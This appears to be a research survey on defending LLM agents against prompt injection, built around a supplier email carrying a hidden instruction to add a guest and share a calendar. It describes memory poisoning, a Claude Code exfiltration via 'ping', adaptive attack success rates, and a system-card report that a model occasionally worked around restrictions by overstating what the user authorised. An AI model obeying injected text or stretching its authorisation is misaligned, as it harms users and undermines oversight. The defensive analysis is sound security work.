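In the simulation, four trusted observations established a fact, and an attacker then added up to 50 false ones through a channel with a trust of 0.2. None of the attacks changed the stored belief, whereas a system that kept the most recent value always accepted the false one. With two possible values, each false observation multiplies the odds of the false value by

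r / (1 − r).

At r = 0.2, this factor is 0.25, so repeating the claim lowers the system's confidence in it. At r = 0.5, repetition has no effect, and above that it helps the attacker. Singh found that the defence failed when r was above about 0.55.

The defence also failed every time the same false claims came through a trusted tool that had read the attacker's data, if the claims inherited the tool's high trust. The attack never succeeded when they kept the low trust of their original source. Singh describes the label tracking needed to preserve that trust level but did not build it, and the experiment assigned each source the correct level in advance. The 0% attack success rate therefore shows what would happen if claims were correctly labelled, but not whether a working system can label them correctly.

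Even with perfect labels, a low trust level makes the system discount true corrections as well as false ones. When a reliable source used a channel with a trust of 0.3, accuracy fell from 100% to 54% on average. If the user's assistant gave all email from suppliers a low trust level, it might ignore a supplier's genuine change of address.

Labels can also become outdated. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) notes that current defences usually check a memory when an agent writes it and do not reassess it later. It recommends version histories, expiry dates and a way to restore earlier states.

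### Keeping summaries untrusted until someone confirms them

In October, Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2026) presented *PerMIT*, a system that applies the two-model design to long-term memory. A protected model plans and uses tools, while a quarantined reader without tools searches the stored material. When the protected model recalls trusted content, it gets the text, but for anything else it gets a handle, a reference that reveals nothing about the content.

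A value counts as trusted only if the user typed it, or if the user or a model checking on the user's behalf confirmed it after seeing the exact text. The quarantined reader can summarise untrusted memories, but the summary remains untrusted when it goes back into memory. If the summary contains "calendar sharing approved", the protected assistant cannot read that sentence until the user or the checking model has accepted it on a confirmation screen that also shows its source and the user's original instruction.

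Jiang and colleagues prove two properties and checked the proofs for a single user in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments. The first is that every argument reaching a sensitive tool is either exactly what the user typed or exactly what the user confirmed for that tool. The second compares two runs, ρ₁ and ρ₂, with the same user inputs and the same random choices but different untrusted content:

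DT(ρ₁) = DT(ρ₂) ⟹ Beh(ρ₁) = Beh(ρ₂).

DT is the full record of what the system displayed and what the user or checking model decided, and Beh is everything the protected model did. The supplier could therefore rewrite the email in any way, and the assistant would act differently only if DT also changed.

Neither property ensures that a confirmation is wise. A confirmation applies to an exact value and a tool, whatever the purpose, time or other details of the call. If the user confirms an outside address as a guest for Tuesday's meeting, the assistant can later invite the same address to the staff meeting without another confirmation. That second invitation would fulfill the request in sentence (b), and the first property would still hold.

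The researchers tested PerMIT on Trojan Hippo, a benchmark in which an attacker plants an instruction in memory that takes effect in a later session. No attack succeeded against any of four models when a language model checked the confirmations. But only 0–10% of attacks succeeded even when the system accepted every confirmation automatically, so the result is better evidence for the handles and the quarantined reader than for the checkers. Nobody has yet tested attacks tailored to fool the checkers. The checkers also reduced usefulness. Across the four models, the combined score for seven memory abilities was 86–96% with ideal decisions but 50–80% with small checking models.

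PerMIT also lets users share confirmations. Once N users have confirmed an entry for a tool, others can use it without checking it themselves. If an attacker controls f of the identities, at least N − f honest reviewers must miss the problem. If each catches it with probability q, the chance that they all miss it is at most

(1 − q)^(N − f).

With N = 10, f = 4 and q = 0.7, this is about 0.07%. The full bound adds a second term for disputed entries that a panel of users restores. In simulations, the risk rose when reviewers tended to make the same mistakes, as they might if every user's agent ran the same model. In a trial with AI agents, none of 12 planted injections reached the shared tier, but 12 is too few to estimate a low failure rate.

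### Labels from another company

PerMIT's rules work because one system controls the memory, the labels and the tools. If one company runs the summariser and another runs the calendar assistant, a summary may arrive with a signed label marking it as trusted because it came from a colleague, but the calendar company never saw the email and did not assign the label.

*When Agentic Trust Crosses Organizational Boundaries* (Li and Xia, 2026) separates six questions that a receiver might confuse. The table applies them to this label.

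| Question | What the calendar company can establish |
| :- | :- |
| Who issued the label? | A valid signature identifies the email company |
| Has anyone changed it? | The signature reveals changes made after signing |
| Does it follow an agreed format and meaning? | Software can check the format, if the companies have agreed on one |
| Does it meet the receiver's policy? | The calendar company decides |
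| Is there enough evidence to act? | This depends on the records the email company supplies, such as the result of a sender check |
| What are the legal consequences? | Laws, contracts or a court decide |

A yes to the first three does not show that the label is correct. Li and Xia stress that a valid signature does not prove that a statement is true or complete. For example, the email company might sign an accurate statement about the colleague's email but leave out that the summary also used the supplier's email. *LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems over Wireless Networks* (2026) adds that the receiver has to keep the verified provenance after delivery, or later steps will have nothing to check.

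A label that expresses a judgement is even harder to verify. Bhatia and Neuman (2026), in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, consider a score for how confident one agent is that an action matches the user's wishes. An agent at another company that receives only the score has to trust it or repeat the assessment, often without the user's original request. Sending the evidence too may expose private conversations. Bhatia and Neuman argue that a bare score is worse than none if the receiver accepts it naively, because engineers tend to treat a number they cannot check as a fact.

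They suggest that this problem may be impossible to solve in principle but offer no proof. Their argument is stronger for judgements about intent than for facts about origin. The email company could disclose that a message passed a sender check without revealing the message's contents. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* similarly suggests that signed documentation from an authenticated maintainer might justify a less restrictive label.

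Bhatia and Neuman conclude that a system should refuse to act on a trust signal it cannot assess. Refusing can cost the user money. In their example of a flat rental, an assistant pays a holding deposit, and the letting agency's agent then demands biometric data and a full bank history. A security monitor correctly stops the process, but the user loses the deposit.

Li and Xia propose that companies attach separate signed statements about authority, origin and later changes to each delegated action, and keep conflicting accounts instead of merging them into one verdict. They have not built or tested this. A simpler precaution is to combine the label that arrives with the receiver's own label for the sender:

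accepted label = label sent ⊔ label of the sender.

If the calendar company has not vetted how the email company assigns labels, it treats the email company as an untrusted sender and changes any T label to U. A U label stays U whoever sends it, so warnings still take effect. If the calendar company relies on the email company's labels, it also accepts any errors in them.

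## When content from an outsider may properly be acted on

The supplier's request to meet on Tuesday at 3 pm, sentence (a), is honest, and the user wants the meeting in the calendar. But the request is untrusted text, and the integrity policy lets only trusted content steer a consequential action, so the assistant cannot book the meeting. If the developer drops the policy, the hidden instruction in sentence (b) can also steer the assistant. The developer needs a rule that lets the assistant act on sentence (a) but not on sentence (b), even though both come from the same email.

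Endorsement, the deliberate decision to trust some content for a stated purpose, provides such a rule. For software to check it, an endorsement has to specify whose content it covers, what kind of content, and for which action. Let E be the set of endorsed combinations. An action a may then use an untrusted value x if

(source(x), type(x), a) ∈ E.

If E contains only (known supplier, start time, create event), the assistant can book Tuesday at 3 pm. It cannot use that time to move another meeting, because the time stays untrusted for every other purpose. The outside address in (b) has no entry in E. The difficulty is deciding what E should contain and who should choose its entries.

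### Booking what suppliers ask for

A user can endorse a whole class of requests by telling the assistant, "Book what suppliers ask for." Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026) accept this kind of delegation in their position paper, *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*. Their condition of instruction integrity requires every action to trace back to an instruction from an authenticated user. If the user explicitly delegates trust to outside content, for instance by telling an agent to follow a recipe, the actions that the content calls for also meet the condition, but only within the scope of the delegation.

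Delegation works well for frequent, similar requests that are easy to undo. For example, a user with ten supplier meetings a week can give one instruction and delete the occasional unwanted event.

But sentence (b) is also a supplier's request, and adding a guest is arguably part of booking a meeting. The user meant meetings between the user and the supplier but didn't think to say so. Someone has to turn the instruction into limits, such as allowing only new events and no outside guest except the sender. Qu and colleagues give no method for this, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists reliably translating ordinary language into enforceable policies as an open challenge.

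Web browsers offer a partial model. As *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out, a page can load new code while it runs, but the browser controls which scripts may load and confines embedded content to a frame with restricted powers. An assistant could likewise have fewer powers when following a supplier's request than when following the user's.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, technical director for platforms research at Britain's NCSC, passes on a suggestion that a model processing someone's content should have only that person's privileges. Under this rule, an assistant handling a supplier's email could add a tentative meeting to the user's calendar, because the supplier can already send the user an invitation. It could not add guests to the staff meeting, because the supplier can't. An attacker who took over a real supplier's account would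 still have only the supplier's privileges.

### Letting only a date through

The developer can instead endorse a type of value. The summariser passes on only a date and a time, software checks that both are valid, and the assistant books the slot using the supplier's address from the user's contacts. The hand-off cannot carry (b) or (c). A working week contains 80 half-hour slots between 9 am and 5 pm, so a choice among them carries at most log₂ 80, or about 6.3 bits, which is far too little to hold an instruction in words.

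A valid date can still cause harm. Suppose the supplier knows that the user's team will hear a rival's bid on Tuesday at 3 pm, and that the assistant moves existing meetings to make room for outside guests. A polite request for that slot would then displace the rival. A type check cannot detect this, because the date is genuine, has the right type, and comes from a sender who may propose times. The harm depends on what else is in the calendar.

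The developer could forbid the assistant from moving existing events and limit how many events each supplier can create, but such rules stop only the harms the developer has foreseen. The supplier might pick a free hour when the colleague who usually questions its prices is on holiday, and no reasonable rule about dates would prevent this. A human secretary would probably book that meeting too. Outsiders who can propose times always have some power over the user's week, which the developer can limit but not eliminate.

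### Asking the user each time

Asking the user to confirm suits actions that are rare and hard to undo, such as sharing the calendar with another company. The user may know something that no email in the inbox mentions, for example that the manager has been on leave all week and could not have approved anything.

However, the user can only judge what the confirmation window shows. Suppose the summariser has turned (b) into "add the project contact to the staff meeting" and (c) into "approved by the manager", and the window repeats both phrases. The user has a project with this supplier, remembers no objection, and accepts. The endorsement is formally valid because the user made a deliberate decision about a specific action, but the assistant has carried out a stranger's request that the user took for a colleague's routine one.

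The window should therefore show facts that software can establish without the summariser, including the full address, whether it is outside the company, and the original sentence with its sender. The user could then see that the person who suggested inviting this address is the one who benefits from it.

An accurate window helps only if people read it, and there is little direct evidence of how carefully they do. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve about 93% of permission requests, which suggests a habit of accepting but does not measure carelessness. If one request in 500 is harmful, users who approve 93% reject 35 of the 500, and the harmful one might always be among those 35 or never. A better test would mix harmful requests with ordinary ones and count how many of the harmful ones users reject. Anthropic also found that users pay less attention as requests accumulate, which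 is more worrying than the approval rate.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats human error as something a secure design has to plan for, and it links two of the eleven real attacks it analyses to such errors. Another of the eleven shows that careful users cannot compensate when a system doesn't ask them to approve a risky command. Claude Code asked for approval before many commands that could send data to unknown servers, but it let the network command `ping` run without asking. In a demonstration, hidden text in a code file got Claude Code to run `ping` and leak secrets through the address lookup that the command performs.

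### Letting a model decide

A model can judge whether a request fits the task, which spares the user most of the questions and handles situations that fixed rules miss. One such system, TaskShield, compares each instruction and tool call with the user's stated goal. If the user asked for the day's meetings, such a model could accept a colleague's request to move one to Thursday and reject an instruction to delete the inbox.

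Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with different safeguards, gives evidence that model-based checks can work well. The company's auto mode, now the default permission setting in Claude Code, combines probes that look for injected instructions in incoming content with a classifier that blocks potentially dangerous tool calls. Anthropic tested it on 110 browser scenarios with ten attempts at each. Auto mode reduced the share of successful attacks on Fable 5.1 from 2.64% to zero. The attacks had been effective against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, but their writers had not tuned them to defeat auto mode.

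Harmful requests that fit the task are harder to judge. Inviting guests is an ordinary part of arranging meetings, and people often share a calendar with someone they are about to meet. A model that considers only relevance could approve both (b) and (c). They are wrong because a stranger asked for them, so the judge needs to know who made the request as well as what it says.

The judge may also accept a false claim of authority. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 does. Internal monitoring also found that, in fewer than 0.01% of completions, Mythos 5.1 worked around restrictions to finish a user's task even though no attacker was involved, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. A model with the power to endorse content could similarly overstate what an endorsement covers.

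Qu and colleagues warn that attackers can adapt to TaskShield's judge because it is a language model. A developer could show the judge only the user's request and the proposed action, so that the supplier cannot write to it directly. Software would then have to add a trustworthy note of where the address came from, or the judge would not flag an extra guest.

### Text that persuades without instructing

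All four methods focus on what the assistant may do at an outsider's request. An outsider can also influence how the assistant makes a decision that the user has asked it to make. Qu and colleagues call this judgement manipulation. In one of their examples, a paper under review describes itself as widely regarded by leading experts as the best work in its field, and the reviewing agent gives it too high a score. The text contains no command, and the agent makes no unauthorised tool call.

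They define judgement integrity as follows. Let q be the user's request, d the outside content the agent has to read, and J(q, d) its decision. Let δ be an addition to the content that would not change the answer of a correct reasoner, such as praise that adds nothing to a paper's technical merit. The agent has judgement integrity if, for every such δ,

J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d),

where d ⊕ δ is the content with the addition.

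The definition is hard to apply to sentence (c). The manager has not approved anything, so the assistant should ignore the sentence. But if the manager had approved, the same words could be relevant evidence. The assistant cannot tell the two cases apart from the text alone, so it can reliably meet the condition only with evidence from outside the email, for instance by asking the manager.

Judgement integrity is one of the four conditions of what Qu and colleagues call intent-to-execution integrity. They compare an agent to a compiler, which should produce a program that does what the source code specifies. An agent similarly turns a user's intent into tool calls and then into computer operations, and each stage can go wrong.

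| Condition | What it requires | A violation in the running example |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Instruction integrity | Actions trace back to an authenticated user, directly or by delegation | The assistant obeys (b) |
| Data flow integrity | Data reaches only destinations that its origin allows | Private meeting notes end up in an invitation to the supplier |
| Judgement integrity | Irrelevant outside text does not change a decision | The assistant believes (c) and decides that sharing is acceptable |
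| Tool integrity | Each tool does only what its description states | A calendar add-on secretly copies the user's contacts |

The argument that these four conditions suffice is that each rules out one way of attacking an agent. At each step, an agent reasons about something, constructs an action or executes it. An attacker can distort the reasoning, cause the wrong tool call, put the wrong data into a correct call, or supply a tool with hidden behaviour. Tools with hidden behaviour are a practical concern, since Qu and colleagues cite an audit in which 26.1% of 42,447 add-on skills for agents had at least one security vulnerability.

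The harmful Tuesday meeting can still satisfy all four conditions. The user delegated the choice of time, the date was sent where it was allowed to go, it was relevant to the decision, and the calendar tool worked as described. The meeting was harmful because the user authorised too much. Intent-to-execution integrity cannot prevent this, since it only requires the assistant to carry out the user's instructions faithfully.

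None of the eleven defences that Qu and colleagues reviewed meets all four conditions. In their assessment, CaMeL, which fixes its plan before reading untrusted data, fully enforces instruction and data flow integrity but does not protect judgement or tool integrity. Five of the eleven partially protect judgement, mostly by detecting or removing suspicious text, but none guarantees it. Qu and colleagues rated the defences by reading their designs, not by running attacks.

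Qu and colleagues explain that judgement is the hardest part because software can keep the supplier's text away from the choice of tools but cannot keep a paper away from the agent reviewing it. They anticipate the complaint that the condition is too vague to use, and reply that naming the gap is worthwhile even while nobody can close it. That is reasonable for a research agenda, but a developer who wants to test the condition still has to know which additions are irrelevant. This is easy for empty praise and hard for a disputed fact. Better models should help, since the strongest ones on *LaunderBench* detected that several pages repeated a single weak source.

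### Whether better models will be enough

Some developers hope to reduce the need for outside rules by training models to rank instructions by source. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) presents a training dataset, IH-Challenge, and describes reliable ranking as a key part of safe deployment. A model learns through reinforcement learning to follow the more trusted instruction when two conflict, while an automated attacker keeps producing new examples. Training GPT-5-Mini this way raised its average score on 16 tests from 84.1% to 94.1%. A calendar assistant with this skill should ignore (b), as long as the summary arrives in a role without authority.

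Ranking suffices only if models learn the distinction well enough to apply it to attacks nobody has written yet, and if the remaining failures are rare enough to accept.

David C disputes the first premise because the technology itself does not distinguish instructions from data, so training has to impose the distinction. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". Programmers can fix the flaw in an ordinary confused deputy, like the compiler that overwrote the billing file. He thinks prompt injection may never have a comparable fix and advises developers to limit the damage instead, mainly with safeguards that do not rely on a model.

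*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* similarly argues from history that software outside a model should enforce the limits. Defenders spent years trying to make image-recognition models robust, but attackers repeatedly got past the defences, and the same has happened with language models. The paper conjectures that persistent attackers will always evade defences inside a model, though it grants that a robust model makes the limits easier to enforce.

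Without a built-in boundary, nobody can guarantee a model's behaviour, but the missing boundary does not determine how often the model fails. Past failures support the conjecture but do not prove it. Failure rates therefore matter, and they have fallen.

The security company Gray Swan runs a benchmark with the British and American governments' AI security institutes and several developers. The benchmark uses 1,804 attacks that worked across several models in public competitions. Anthropic reports the probability that an attacker succeeds at least once within a given number of attempts.

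| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The best model from another company, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most others were between 24% and 53%. Comparisons between companies are approximate because the other models ran on their public services, which may include extra safeguards. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security company PromptArmor, describes itself as the only benchmark known to have produced successful attacks on Google's newer Gemini 4 Carbon, which suggests that the model is resistant but not immune.

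OpenAI's results also show progress. In August, TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol failed against about 0.05% of direct attacks in chat and 3.77% of indirect ones. October figures for its successor, GPT-6 Sol, imply failure rates of 0.01% and 2.87% (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). If the tests are the same, indirect attacks became about a quarter less successful. Indirect attacks, such as poisoned emails, still succeed far more often than direct ones. OpenAI also describes GPT-6 Astra, its larger model, as significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol.

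A low rate per attempt can still mean many successes. At 2.87%, an attacker who sends one email to each of 1,000 users can expect about 29 successes. An attacker with a single target can try again. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 2.87%, the chance of at least one success passes 50% at the 24th attempt. Real attempts are not independent, so the formula often overstates the risk. For the older Claude Opus 4.6 in one computer-use test, VentureBeat reports a success rate of 17.8% for one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. The formula would give more than 99% after 24 attempts. In some scenarios, almost everything the attacker tried evidently failed, but the overall risk still more than quadrupled. Repeated attempts also give defenders a chance to notice the attack, so David C recommends logging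 failed tool calls.

A success rate also depends on which attacks are tested. When Anthropic released Opus 5, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported a rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark and no successes in 129 browser scenarios. In the September results, the same model's rate was 4.8%, after Anthropic had added 670 attacks and nine scenarios to its reporting. On a new set of 110 browser scenarios, attackers succeeded in seven with the safeguards off and in none with auto mode. Changes to the test could explain the whole difference between the earlier and later results.

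Attackers succeed much more often when they adapt to their target. OpenAI found that GPT-Red, its automated attacker, succeeded against the older GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. Gray Swan built a similar tool for coding agents and trained it on the 40 scenarios it later attacked, with 200 attempts at each. The table gives the results for models that reason before they answer, with and without the probes that inspect incoming content.

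| Model | Successful attempts, no probes | Scenarios breached, no probes | Successful attempts, with probes | Scenarios breached, with probes |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 38 of 40 | 13% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 91% | 40 of 40 | 18% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19% | 36 of 40 | 16% | 35 of 40 |

Anthropic regards this as a stress test. A real attacker usually does not know the target's exact set-up and cannot practise on it. The probes cut the share of successful attempts on Fable 5.1 by more than three quarters, yet an attacker with 200 attempts still succeeded in nearly every scenario.

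The detailed results support both sides of the dispute. Anthropic's software diverts requests that resemble cyberattacks to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and it diverted about 64% of Fable 5.1's requests in the test. Every successful attack came through the older model, and none succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Fable 5.1 may therefore be extremely resistant, although the requests left to it may also have contained weaker attacks. The user was still exposed, because the software sent some of the attacker's text to the older model. A chained workflow carries the same risk if the developer upgrades the calendar assistant but leaves an old model summarising the inbox.

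The two camps recommend overlapping measures. Anthropic adds probes and an action classifier to its trained models, and the systems researchers welcome more robust models. They disagree about whether a model may be the last barrier before a consequential action. David C advises against using a language model if a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk. For the calendar assistant, the answer can depend on the action. The user can delete an unwanted meeting but cannot take back what the supplier has read in a shared calendar.

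Ranking instructions by source also doesn't settle whether to act on the honest request. A model that gave the supplier's email no authority would always refuse (b), but it would still need the user's own instructions to determine whether the user wants to meet this supplier on Tuesday at 3 pm.
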